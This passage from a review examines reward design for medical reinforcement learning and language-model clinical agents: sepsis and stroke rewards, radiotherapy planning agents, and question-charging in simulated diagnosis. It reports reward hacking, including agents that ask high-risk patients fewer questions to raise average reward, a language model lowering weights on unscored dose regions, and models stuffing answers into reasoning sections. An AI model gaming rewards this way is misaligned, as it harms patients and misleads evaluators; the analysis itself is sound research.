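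The designers also make Φ shrink over time, which they say forces the agent to stabilise patients early. But under their formula, the agent earns the same total reward for two patients if their stays are equally long, their first and last states are the same and their treatment penalties are equal, even if one recovered on the first day and the other on the last. The shrinking therefore rewards shorter stays but not earlier recovery within a stay.

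The confidence component can reward a measurement as if it were an improvement. If, for example, a 12-hour-old normal reading counts for 30 percent of its full value and a new one counts in full, repeating the test earns reward even though the patient has not changed. The *medR* agents cannot order tests, but doctors test some patients more often than others, which affects the rewards the agents learn from.

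### How medR chooses among its candidates

The language model writes the weights into each candidate, so nobody sets them by hand. The designers then score every candidate by how well its total reward for each recorded stay correlates with each of these:

- survival, combined with the share of time that the SOFA score stayed near its level on admission;
- how recent the measurements were;
- improvement in the patient's measurements, less the dose of treatment.

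They keep the candidates on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other candidate can beat on one score without doing worse on another. They then choose the one closest to an ideal point. This avoids an explicit weighted sum, but measuring the distance still requires deciding how much a shortfall on one score matters relative to another. The survival test has the same weakness as the test of Fang and colleagues' learned cost, because a reward that measured only how ill patients were could also do well on it.

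The designers tested *medR* on 7,501 patients with sepsis, 2,168 on ventilators and 857 on dialysis. They graded all the policies with a separate reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. They used importance sampling to estimate each policy's total reward, with higher totals being better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' treatment) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
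| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Intermediate only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Survival and intermediate | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR*, written by GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

They report that *medR* scored 77, 67 and 60 percent higher than doctors. These percentages mean little because the grading reward has no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change them. By the same calculation, the ordinary survival reward also beat doctors by 60 percent in dialysis, and the intermediate reward beat them by 76 percent in sepsis. *medR* clearly beat the hand-designed rewards only in ventilation. In sepsis, its confidence interval overlapped with the best alternative's, and in dialysis, the intervals ran from about −53 to −17 for *medR* and from about −51 to −17 for the survival reward.

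Grading every policy with the same separate reward avoids the circularity that Tan and colleagues described. But DeepSeek-R1's reward is another proxy, and a high score under it may only mean that two language models define good treatment similarly.

### A stroke outcome that also records severity

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* examines a problem that affects even outcomes patients care about. The preprint's only author, Kihun Rhee, works for the South Korean medical AI company JLK, and the data come from one registry. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients treated at 20 Korean hospitals after April 2018 for a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The agent chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots or lower cholesterol, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

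The outcome was the modified Rankin Scale three months later, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward at the end was

−(score / 6) − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1

One point of disability costs 0.167, and death costs 0.467 more than the most severe disability.

A patient's score after three months depends much more on how severe the stroke was than on the treatment. Suppose patients with mild strokes average a score of 1 and those with severe strokes average 4, whichever drugs they receive. If doctors give one drug mainly to patients with mild strokes, that drug will appear to work better in the records even though it had no effect. An agent could avoid this error by comparing only equally ill patients, but only if its state fully captures severity and its model uses that information correctly.

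Rhee tried 14 rewards. With the standard one, the estimated gain over doctors was +0.0069, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Another reward subtracted 0.2 if the patient deteriorated markedly within 72 hours, the kind of intermediate signal designers often add. With this reward, the estimated gain rose to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

This second result also passed a common test for unrecorded differences between patients. The E-value measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to influence both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. Here it was 18.4, which looks very robust, although Rhee had to use a non-standard conversion to calculate it. The test does not address recorded severity that affects the estimate through the reward.

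### Removing baseline prognosis

To check for this, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 features that did not include treatment. The prediction for each patient came from a model trained on other patients. The new final reward was

−(actual score − predicted score) / 6

When a patient ends with a score of 3, the reward is now 0.167 if the predicted score was 4 and −0.333 if it was 1. Rhee applied the same correction to early deterioration.

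| Final score | Early deterioration | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | Not included | +0.0069 |
| As recorded | As recorded | +0.0101 |
| Prognosis removed | Not included | +0.0033 |
| Prognosis removed | As recorded | −0.0065 |
| Prognosis removed | Prognosis removed | +0.0025 |

With prognosis removed from both parts, the gain was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29). When only the final score was corrected (fourth row), the agent appeared significantly worse than the doctors. Rhee found a similar pattern in 35,744 patients with one-year scores, where the gain fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

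Subtracting each patient's predicted score should not have changed the agent's gain over the doctors, because the prediction is the same whichever drugs the agent recommends and so shifts the value of every policy equally. The fall therefore suggests that the estimated gain had included differences between patients. The agent's state contained only 421 features, so the prediction model probably picked up some differences that the state had missed. The new reward also drops the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a score of 0 or 1, which may also have affected the gain.

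### Limits of the correction

The prediction model can remove some of the real benefit of treatment along with prognosis. If nearly all patients of a certain kind receive a drug that works, the model predicts good scores for them and the correction subtracts the drug's effect. Rhee estimates that this could hide up to 27 percent of a benefit. Adjusting +0.0033 for this gives +0.0045, which is still below the original estimate. The 27 percent figure comes from an analysis of statins, which 90 percent of patients received, and assumes that the drug helps everyone equally. The model also explains only about 70 percent of the variation in scores, so the corrected scores may still reflect some prognosis. Rhee presents the method as a stress test, not as an estimate of the drugs' effects.

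The study also does not prove that the gain was zero. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fully corrected estimate runs from −0.002 to +0.007, which just includes the original +0.0069. But even the largest three-month estimate, +0.0101, is about 6 percent of one point on the disability scale, and one point is the smallest difference researchers usually consider important for a patient. Rhee accepts that a smaller average gain could matter across a whole population, though detecting it would take a randomised trial.

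The stroke problem also had little of the sequential structure that makes reinforcement learning useful, because 98.3 percent of the state features barely changed between the two decisions. Doctors in these hospitals mostly followed guidelines, which left little to improve. The result is therefore weak evidence about ventilation, where patients change every hour and practice varies.

The outcome may have been a poor choice for these drugs anyway, because their main purpose is to prevent another stroke, and most of a patient's disability after three months comes from the first one. Rhee looked directly at further strokes caused by blocked arteries and found no significant reduction in any of the treatment comparisons.

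Ventilator-free days are open to the same objection. Patients with milder lung disease come off the ventilator sooner whatever the settings, so the IntelliLung reward also reflects how ill patients were at the start. Yousuf and colleagues could repeat their evaluation after subtracting each patient's predicted ventilator-free days. If the agents' advantage over doctors shrank, the original estimates would have the same weakness.

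### Evaluation standards

Rhee proposes a checklist of six steps for studies that learn treatment from records.

| Step | Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train a separate model to estimate the policy's value (fitted Q-evaluation), and distrust the agent's own estimate if it is at least twice as large | The agents' own estimates were 5 to 131 times larger |
| 2 | Use importance sampling only if the effective sample is at least 10 percent of patients | 0.21 percent |
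| 3 | Test sensitivity to unrecorded factors | Strong result for the reward with the deterioration penalty |
| 4 | Remove baseline prognosis from the reward | The gain lost statistical significance |
| 5 | Compare with methods that do not use reinforcement learning | One method left a small benefit, about 0.05 points of disability |
| 6 | Check whether results hold across subgroups | A possible difference by stroke severity, for future trials to test |

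Rhee applied the list to the AI Clinician and two later studies, and found none reported the first step or any of the last three. Yousuf and colleagues did use fitted Q-evaluation, while *medR* relied on importance sampling. Rhee derived the steps from problems in this one registry and says that other researchers still need to validate them. The thresholds are partly a matter of convention, and passing all six steps would not show that the reward measured the right thing.

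The survey by Zhao covers more of the path from an idea to routine care. Its "evidence ladder" has six rungs:

1. Formulation: clinicians and other stakeholders check that the states, actions and rewards make clinical sense.
2. Identification: researchers check whether the records can support the comparison, given missing data and the reasons doctors chose each treatment.
3. Estimation: they estimate the policy's value with several methods and report the uncertainty.
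4. Stress testing: they vary the reward, the patient groups and the assumptions to find out where the policy fails.
5. Prospective study: clinicians use the system under controlled conditions, often after a silent trial in which it makes recommendations that nobody acts on.
6. Lifecycle monitoring: the hospital keeps checking results after adoption.

Rhee's steps belong to the second, third and fourth rungs, as does the Roggeveen test of policies under different weights. Completing a higher rung does not make up for skipping a lower one. For example, a hospital could run a careful prospective study of an agent that is rewarded for the wrong outcome.

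Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" for each study. Researchers would list every part of the reward with its scale and timing, all the limits, and the people who chose them. They would also explain why improving any proxy should benefit patients, record the policies they rejected, and name the highest rung they had reached. Where people disagree about how to combine outcomes, Zhao prefers a range of trade-offs to a single weighted score. On a card for IntelliLung, its designers would have to justify counting a patient who dies on day 27 as a better result than some survivors. They planned a prospective study in hospitals in Germany, Spain and Poland, and would need to settle that question before starting it.

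## Radiotherapy planning: an agent that adjusts weights to meet dose limits

Radiotherapy damages healthy tissue around a tumour as well as the tumour. A physician prescribes a dose for the tumour, measured in grays (Gy), and sets dose limits for nearby organs. A planner then uses software to design beams that come as close as possible to meeting both, and the physician approves the plan. Many reinforcement learning agents in this field operate the planning software instead of treating the patient. They can practise as freely as the insulin agents did in their simulator, and people can inspect the finished plan before any patient receives it.

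### From dose limits to weights

The dose varies within an organ, so many limits state how much of the organ may receive more than a given dose. A dose–volume limit for a parotid gland (one of the large saliva glands) might allow no more than 50 percent of its volume to receive over 20 Gy. Suppose the gland has ten equal parts that receive 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 25, 35, 45 and 60 Gy. Four parts, or 40 percent, exceed 20 Gy, so the plan meets the limit. It would still meet the limit if the 60 Gy part received 70 Gy instead. Planners read these percentages from a dose–volume histogram, a curve that shows, for each dose, the share of the organ that receives at least that much.

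Dose–volume limits are awkward to impose directly. If half of the gland may exceed 20 Gy, the software has to choose which half, and even if the gland is divided into only ten parts, there are 252 ways to choose five. The limits can also conflict. *On correlations in IMRT planning aims* (2016) describes how planners relax limits they cannot meet together and turn them into competing objectives.

Planning software therefore commonly minimises a weighted sum. Madondo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy*, give a typical version, added up over every small volume of tissue:

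tumour weight × (dose − prescribed dose)² + organ weight × (dose)²

They call this a standard proxy for the clinical objective, because it does not contain the limits that the plan has to meet.

An invented example with a single beam shows why planners have to retune the weights. The prescription is 70 Gy, the tumour must receive at least 66.5 Gy, and the parotid may receive at most 26 Gy. The tumour's weight is 1.

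| Share of tumour dose reaching the gland | Gland's weight | Tumour dose | Gland dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 | 62.4 Gy | 21.8 Gy |
| 35% | 0.4 | 66.7 Gy | 23.4 Gy |
| 38% | 0.4 | 66.2 Gy | 25.1 Gy |
| 38% | 0.3 | 67.1 Gy | 25.5 Gy |

With equal weights, the software spares the gland more than necessary and gives the tumour too little radiation. Reducing the gland's weight to 0.4 satisfies both limits for the first patient but not for the second, whose gland is closer to the beam. If half the dose reached the gland, no weight would satisfy both limits, and the physician would have to decide which one to relax.

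A real plan has thousands of machine settings and a dozen or more organs, so retuning can take hours. *An integrated solution of deep reinforcement learning for automatic IMRT treatment planning* (2023) adds that hospitals under time pressure often accept plans that could be improved further. When an agent's plans are better than clinical ones, the reason may therefore be that the human planners ran out of time.

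### Agents that take over the retuning

In *Developing Intelligent Reinforcement Learning Bots for Radiation Therapy Treatment Planning*, a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Yang (2026) trained an agent to operate a commercial planning program for head-and-neck cancer. The agent receives the tumour's coverage and maximum dose, the dose to each of five organs, the current target for each organ, and how far the plan is from those targets. At each step it raises or lowers one organ's median-dose target by 4 Gy. The program's weights stay fixed, and changing the targets serves the same purpose as changing the weights would.

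After each step, the agent's reward is the reduction in a weighted loss. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would reward worse plans.) Every gray above an organ's reference dose adds one point to the loss, multiplied by the organ's weight, and every gray below it subtracts half a point. The agent is therefore rewarded for reducing an organ's dose below the reference, which a limit alone would not encourage. The tumour has a weight of 4, which applies to both underdosing and hot spots.

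Yang trained the agent on 20 patients and compared its plans for 100 other patients with their clinical plans, after scaling the plans to give the same tumour coverage.

| Organ | Weight | Reference dose | Clinical plans, median dose | Agent's plans, median dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left parotid | 1 | 15 Gy | 17.1 Gy | 15.6 Gy |
| Right parotid | 1 | 15 Gy | 15.7 Gy | 12.2 Gy |
| Oral cavity | 0.8 | 22 Gy | 24.8 Gy | 25.7 Gy |
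| Larynx | 0.4 | 26 Gy | 23.7 Gy | 27.3 Gy |
| Pharynx | 0.4 | 26 Gy | 35.5 Gy | 32.1 Gy |

The agent took about 12 minutes per plan. Doses to the right parotid, larynx and pharynx differed from those in the clinical plans by statistically significant amounts, and of the three only the larynx received more radiation. For a single patient with the average doses, the lower dose to the right parotid would add 2.1 points to the agent's reward and the higher dose to the larynx would subtract 1.0, so the exchange would increase the reward. The larynx's low weight cannot fully explain its higher dose, because the pharynx has the same weight and received less radiation than in the clinical plans.

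With the agent, planners no longer have to retune the weights for each patient, but its designer has to choose a second set of weights, for the reward, and use it for every patient. Yang set these reward weights with advice from medical physicists and acknowledges that the best values may differ between patients.

A second agent, trained on 40 patients and tested on 44, lets the physician choose between sparing both parotids and sparing only one. Sparing only one reduces the other's weight from 1 to 0.1. Yang describes a patient with a tumour at the right base of the tongue, whose physician had asked the planner to spare only the left parotid and had set no limit for the right.

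| Plan | Left parotid, median dose | Right parotid, median dose |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical plan | 20.0 Gy | 54.2 Gy |
| Agent, sparing the left only | 12.8 Gy | 57.5 Gy |
| Agent, sparing both | 23.6 Gy | 25.5 Gy |

The parotid part of the reward favours the last plan over the second by 3.5 points when the glands have equal weights, but favours the second by 5.5 points when the right gland's weight is 0.1. The clinical plan had followed the physician's instructions, but another available plan more than halved the dose to the right gland while giving the left 3.6 Gy more. The physician might still have refused it, for example to avoid any risk of undertreating disease near the right gland. Yang suggests showing the physician both of the agent's plans, which is more informative than asking for a weight.

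Yang's third system learns to predict how each adjustment will change the dose, then picks the adjustment with the best weighted score. A planner can change the weights for one patient without retraining the system. In 40 test patients, no organ received a significantly higher dose than in the clinical plans. Yang accepts that the comparison may have been biased because the clinical plans split the treatment into two successive courses, while the system planned a single combined course.

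Madondo and colleagues' agent changes the weights themselves in plans for proton therapy, where a patient's weight loss or a shrinking tumour can shift the dose enough to require a new plan. The agent receives the full dose–volume histograms of three target regions and 12 organs, and chooses among 22 preset changes to the weights. Its reward is the change in a 150-point score that combines published criteria with the hospital's guidelines. The researchers trained a separate agent for each patient, using the original scan and simulated changes in anatomy.

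In eight patients, the two versions of the agent scored 139.6 and 141.5 on average, compared with 136.3 for a human planner. The agents trained to maximise this score, so it favours them. Because the score adds up the results for all structures, small gains in several organs can hide a poor result in one.

*Automated Treatment Planning for Interstitial HDR Brachytherapy for Locally Advanced Cervical Cancer* (2025) describes a similar agent, trained on seven patients, that changes one planning weight at a time by a fixed amount.

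### Ten limits and twelve weights

*RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to retune the planning weights. A separate model predicts a suitable dose distribution from the patient's anatomy, and the planning software searches for a deliverable plan close to it. The language model sets 12 weights for the software, each between 0.25 and 4. It receives a quick estimate of each proposal's quality and can run the full software up to three times.

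The score is the average amount by which a plan breaks ten dose limits. For example, the hottest 0.1 cm³ of the spinal cord may receive at most 45 Gy, and each parotid may average at most 26 Gy. The software does not enforce these limits, so the agent can meet them only by adjusting the weights. The researchers tested 600 cases, using ten predicted doses for each of 60 head-and-neck patients.

| | Expert plans | All weights at 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
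|---|---|---|---|
| Individual limits met | 73.7% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Plans that met every limit | 15.0% | 13.0% | 20.5% |

A rule that rejected any plan breaking a limit would have rejected 85 percent of the experts' plans. Even with untuned weights, the software met more of the individual limits than the experts did, so the count of limits met is a doubtful measure of quality. The average also counts every excess gray equally, although too much radiation to the spinal cord can cause paralysis and too much to a parotid can cause a dry mouth.

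Two of the 12 weights control the dose to the back of the neck and to a ring of tissue around the target, where the dose should fall off quickly. None of the ten limits covers either region. By the end of planning, GPT-5.6 Sol had lowered the weight for the back of the neck in 74 percent of cases and for the ring in 65 percent. If the lower weights increased the dose to these regions, the score would not change.

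This gives the agent a clear opportunity for reward hacking, but the results do not establish that it happened. The agent's plans were on average closer to the experts' dose distributions than the untuned plans were. Miao and colleagues warn against attributing effects to single weights, and they describe the improvements as benchmark gains, not as evidence of clinical benefit.

### What physicians accept

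A plan can meet every listed limit and still be unacceptable. A dose–volume histogram records how much of an organ receives each dose but not which parts, so two plans with identical histograms can have hot spots in different places. Physicians therefore also examine the dose on the patient's scans. *On correlations in IMRT planning aims* notes that several competing plans can satisfy a hospital's criteria, leaving the choice to visual inspection and personal preference.

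A plan can also meet the limits without being as good as it could be. For *Knowledge‐based planning for the radiation therapy treatment plan quality assurance* (2022), two planners deliberately made mediocre plans for 25 patients, which met the clinical dose requirements even though better sparing was possible. The limits themselves vary. *Dysphagia optimized knowledge‐based planning for head and neck cancer* (2026) uses a maximum mean dose of 40 Gy for the larynx, compared with 45 Gy in RadOncGym, so a plan with a mean larynx dose of 43 Gy would meet only the RadOncGym limit.

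There is little evidence that physicians would accept the agents' plans. Yang had experienced medical physicists check the plans' overall quality, but physicians are responsible for approving plans for treatment. Miao and colleagues state that any plan from their system would still need expert clinical review. High plan scores are a poor substitute for evidence of physician approval. According to *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application* (2023), an earlier prostate agent averaged 8.76 out of 9. An average that close to the maximum leaves little room to distinguish a good plan from one with a fault that the score omits.

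*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (2017), a small study of planning without reinforcement learning, shows how much the preferred plan can depend on who reviews it. Physicians compared plans they had made with the usual clinical plans, without knowing which was which, and considered all of them acceptable. For ten prostate patients, the physician who had made the plans preferred the clinical plan in six cases and their own in two. A second physician preferred the clinical plan in three cases and the first physician's plan in five.

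A convincing test of an agent would therefore need several physicians to approve or reject its plans and clinical plans without knowing which were which. If they also marked the region responsible for each rejection, designers would learn which limits were missing from the score.

### Choosing the dose of each session

Hospitals usually divide the prescribed dose into equal daily sessions, called fractions, so that healthy tissue can recover between them. Some agents instead choose each session's dose during treatment, based on how the tumour responds, so the physician has no complete plan to approve at the start.

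Moreau, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation*, trained such agents on simulated tissue. Healthy and cancerous cells grow and divide on a 50-by-50 grid, competing for glucose and oxygen, and each dose kills some of both. After each session, the first of two rewards is

(cancer cells killed − 5 × healthy cells killed) / 100,000

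Destroying the tumour earns a further 0.5 points, minus 1 point for every 3,000 healthy cells lost over the whole treatment. Failure subtracts 1 point. The second reward also subtracts 1 point for every 200 Gy, to represent long-term harm that the simulation omits.

The researchers trained two kinds of agent with each reward. The daily agent chose doses between 1 and 5 Gy in steps of 0.5 Gy. The flexible agent could choose any dose in that range and wait 12 to 72 hours before the next one. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated treatments.

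| Schedule | Sessions | Total dose | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.8 | 65.6 Gy | 2 Gy every day |
| Daily agent, first reward | 10.9 | 35.6 Gy | A few high doses, then about 3 Gy a day |
| Daily agent, second reward | 8.2 | 32.1 Gy | High doses throughout |
| Flexible agent, first reward | 35.1 | 38.5 Gy | Just over 1 Gy every 12 hours |
| Flexible agent, second reward | 38.1 | 39.4 Gy | Just over 1 Gy every 12 hours |

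All four agents destroyed the tumour every time, while the standard schedule did so 99 percent of the time. Penalising radiation shortened the daily agent's treatment but barely changed the flexible agent's. The flexible agent stayed close to the smallest dose and shortest interval allowed, so the permitted range probably influenced its schedule more than the reward did. Moreau and colleagues conclude that treatment should start with high doses and then reduce them, but only one of the four agents clearly did so.

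The dose savings are weak evidence of what would happen in real patients, because the simulated tissue contains no vulnerable organs, its healthy cells recover too well, and the beam is almost perfectly accurate. Moreau and colleagues also chose the reward constants to make training stable, not to reflect clinical priorities.

Total dose is a poor proxy for long-term harm because large sessions do more late damage per gray. Radiotherapists commonly compare schedules with the formula

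total dose × (1 + dose per session / 3)

With the average session dose, the formula gives about 74 for the daily agent under either reward. The penalty on radiation reduced the agent's total dose by 10 percent but, by this measure, did not reduce the expected late damage. A penalty on the formula's result would have penalised each gray more heavily in large sessions than in small ones.

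## Language-model clinical agents: charging for each question

Most of the agents described so far received their measurements automatically and only had to choose a treatment. A clinician talking to a patient also has to decide what to ask and when to stop asking. Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to do both. Questions take time, so a designer may subtract a small penalty from the reward each time the model asks one. The larger the penalty, the more another question has to improve the decision to be worth asking.

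### Three simulated tasks

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on three simulated tasks. In the refill task, the agent decides whether to renew a prescription for a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. In the diagnosis task, it assesses a patient with chest or abdominal pain and chooses among five actions, including emergency treatment. In the dosing task, it chooses no dose, a reduced dose or a full dose of an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots), balancing the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding.

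Each simulated patient has a hidden condition and a set of findings that are either present or absent, such as signs of declining kidney function. At each turn, the agent asks about one finding or commits to an action, which ends the case. Its reward is

(utility of the action, given the patient's true condition) − 0.03 × (number of questions)

Murphy and Saenz set the utilities by hand. For one patient with abdominal pain and a hidden emergency, an agent that asks four questions and then gives emergency treatment scores 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. An agent that asks one question and admits the patient to hospital without emergency treatment scores 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. The difference in utility between the two actions, 0.75, equals the penalty for 25 questions.

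The researchers knew every probability in the simulator, so they could calculate the best possible policy exactly. This policy has no more information about the patient than the agent does. Before each question, it calculates how the possible answers would change the best action, and it stops when no question is expected to improve the decision by more than 0.03. In the diagnosis task, it averages 3.9 questions.

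Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models. The model attempted each case eight times, and training made the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in lower-scoring attempts less likely. All the choices in an attempt shared one score, so the score did not show which questions helped.

### A higher average from fewer questions

In the diagnosis task, this training raised the average value on 60 new cases from 0.251 to 0.285, while the number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8. However, value for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. These are averages over three training runs.

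Asking 0.7 fewer questions reduces the charges by about 0.02, so more than half of the 0.034 gain came from asking less rather than from choosing better actions. The harm to high-risk patients barely shows in the overall average because they were only two of the 60 patients. Their loss of 0.062 each lowers the average by just 0.002.

Murphy and Saenz also measured how often at least one of 12 attempts at a case came within 0.03 of the best policy's result. The untrained model achieved this for one of the two high-risk patients. Two of the three trained versions did the same, but the third achieved it for neither patient, so the average success rate fell from 0.50 to 0.33 after training. The researchers acknowledge that results from two patients can illustrate what can go wrong but can't measure how often it does.

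Murphy and Saenz describe the shorter conversations as a shortcut that exploits the reward. However, the best policy under this reward asks more than twice as many questions as the trained agent, so training found an easy improvement and missed a larger one. This differs from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, where a perfect optimiser of the surrogate would have harmed patients. A charge can be low enough that the best policy is still careful, yet too high for the policy that training finds. Murphy and Saenz used a charge of 0.03 throughout, so their results do not show whether a lower one would have prevented the decline.

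### Refills: losing careful habits

For the refill task, the researchers trained the model on 800 demonstrations of good practice, then applied reinforcement learning. Seven of the 60 test patients were high-risk.

| Refill agent | Average value | High-risk value | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After demonstrations | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Then rewarded for outcome | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
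| Then also given credit for informative questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

The demonstrations made the agent more careful with dangerous cases, but it also asked low-risk patients too many questions, which lowered its average value. Reinforcement learning then raised the average well above its original level but reduced high-risk value to less than a quarter of what the demonstrations had achieved. A developer who looked only at average value would have chosen the agent in the third row.

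The 12-attempt measure did not reveal the problem either. After the demonstrations and after both kinds of further training, at least one of the 12 attempts came close to the best result for every high-risk patient. A real patient gets only one attempt, but an agent that succeeds just a quarter of the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 12.

Murphy and Saenz therefore audit the conversations. They look for decisions made after at most one question, emergency treatment without supporting findings, overuse of a middling action that works acceptably in common cases, and excessive questioning of low-risk patients. They also report high-risk results separately. Someone must define the high-risk subgroup and the necessary evidence in advance, much as with a hard limit.

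### Credit for informative questions

To help the model recognise useful questions, Murphy and Saenz added a credit during training:

credit for a question = λ × (uncertainty before the answer − uncertainty after it)

Here λ is a weight, unrelated to the multiplier in earlier sections. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when the hidden condition is known and highest when all conditions are equally likely. For three equally likely conditions, entropy is 1.10. If an answer makes one condition 80 percent likely and the others 10 percent each, entropy falls to 0.64. At the weight of 0.2 used for diagnosis, the credit for that question is 0.09, three times its charge. A repeated question receives no credit. The researchers removed the credit when they tested the agents.

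The total credit over a case depends only on how uncertain the agent is at the start and at the end. Unlike the potential-based terms described earlier, the credits change which policy is best, because the agent is rewarded for finishing with more certainty. It receives this reward even when the certainty is misplaced. If a patient with an emergency has a normal first finding, the agent is rewarded for becoming more confident that nothing is wrong. Murphy and Saenz point out another weakness, that an answer can reduce uncertainty without affecting the treatment.

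They also tried training the two skills separately. In one phase the model could only ask questions, and in the other it chose an action using the findings it had gathered. The table gives the diagnosis results. Its third column adds the charges back to show how good the actions were on their own.

| Diagnosis agent | Average value | Value before charges | High-risk value | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
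| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.33 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Rewarded for outcome | 0.285 | 0.34 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.38 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, best version | 0.329 | 0.46 | 0.248 | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, final version | 0.304 | 0.45 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

The credit helped most clearly among the 35 moderate-risk patients. At least one attempt came close to the best result for 67 percent of them with the credit and 38 percent without it. The gain in average value was small, and the ranges across the three runs overlapped. Even with the credit, the agent asked high-risk patients only 1.1 to 1.5 questions.

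Training in separate phases led the agent to choose much better actions but ask many more questions. The extra questions meant it rarely came close to the best result for low-risk patients. The researchers did one training run and picked the best version using the test patients, so that version's figures are optimistic.

Whether the extra questions were worthwhile depends on the charge. At 0.03, the final version trained in separate phases scores slightly below the agent with the credit. At any charge below about 0.027, it would score higher even if both agents behaved exactly the same. The 0.03 charge was not based on evidence about the burden a question places on a patient or a clinic, so a ranking this sensitive to it is weak evidence of which agent a hospital should prefer.

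The credit also failed to make up for missing demonstrations. Murphy and Saenz taught another diagnosis agent after removing 70 percent of the high-risk examples. In 200 new cases, its average value was 0.337 overall and −0.285 for the 14 high-risk patients. Training with the credit raised the high-risk average to 0.092 but lowered the overall average to 0.236. The share of high-risk patients with at least one near-best result in 12 attempts fell from 100 to 14 percent. When the researchers removed all the high-risk examples, the agent never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning would have had no successful attempt to learn from.

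### How much credit to give

The researchers compared several values of the weight λ in the dosing task. A useful question there reduces entropy by about 0.33, so the credit offsets the charge of 0.03 when λ is at least 0.09. The best policy asks 2.77 questions on average.

| Weight λ | Questions | Average value | Value before charges | High-clot-risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.76 | −0.022 | 0.061 | 0.396 |
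| 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 | 0.030 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 | 0.027 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 | 0.044 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 | 0.032 | 0.446 |

A weight of 0.1 brought the number of questions close to the best policy's, as the calculation predicted, but a weight of 0.03 gave the highest average value and the fewest questions. Murphy and Saenz explain that asking questions can improve the score only a little in this task, because even the best policy scores 0.075 more than giving every patient the same dose without asking anything.

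The column before charges, however, shows that none of the trained agents chose better doses on average than the untrained model. The two with a higher average value after charges improved on it entirely by asking fewer questions. These are single runs with small differences, so the order of the trained agents could easily change.

The last column shows how an audit of one subgroup can mislead. The agent with a weight of 0.03 scored best for the six patients at high risk of a clot, although it stopped after a single question 93 percent of the time. An agent that readily gives strong treatment will do well for patients who need it, even if it has gathered little information about them. The harm from this tendency would show up in patients at high risk of bleeding, so an audit of this task has to include both groups.

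These results all come from one small model and invented patients who always answer correctly, and no clinician has validated the utilities. The experiments are evidence that average reward can rise while an agent becomes less careful, but they don't show how often this would happen in a clinic. Murphy and Saenz plan to test a larger model and have a clinician review conversations without knowing how each agent was trained.

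### Penalising the form of an answer

Other researchers have tried to discourage shortcuts with explicit penalties. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, worked on multiple-choice medical questions, where the model has to write out its reasoning in a marked section and then answer. Models rewarded for correct answers sometimes put the answer straight into the reasoning section with no argument, or wrote their reasoning outside it. The proposed reward is

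w₁ × (score for the answer) − w₂ × (penalty for revealing the answer early) − w₃ × (penalty for text before the reasoning section)

A correct answer in the right format scores 1. A second program detects early answers by measuring how closely the reasoning resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score exceeds a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. The other penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

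Tarek and Beheshti report better-formatted reasoning, less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with their baselines. But both penalties measure form, which is a proxy for reasoning. A model could avoid them by filling the section with medical text irrelevant to its answer. The reward for a correct answer can also outweigh the penalties. If w₁ is 1, w₂ is 0.5 and the resemblance is 0.8, a correct answer with no reasoning still earns 0.6, while a wrong answer after careful reasoning earns 0.

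### Rewards with a safety veto

In some recent designs, one safety failure cancels the entire reward. The simplest example is *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026), a simulated emergency department for testing language models. It grades 195 tasks against 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, 515 of which are critical to safety. The reward is the share of criteria met, or zero if the agent fails any safety-critical one. Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one critical criterion in 27.5 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 34.0 percent.

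Dent used this reward only to evaluate models and warns against training on it unchanged. In a small trial of tasks that called for restraint, models already met 93 percent of the criteria, so training might teach them to avoid the listed mistakes without improving their judgement. GRPO could also learn little from the hardest tasks. If all eight attempts at a case fail a critical criterion, they all score zero, and the reward does not distinguish a near miss from a much worse failure.

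Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, describe their safety rule as a strict veto. When they rank two answers, the one with fewer safety violations wins, however good the other is. For training, they convert this into a penalty:

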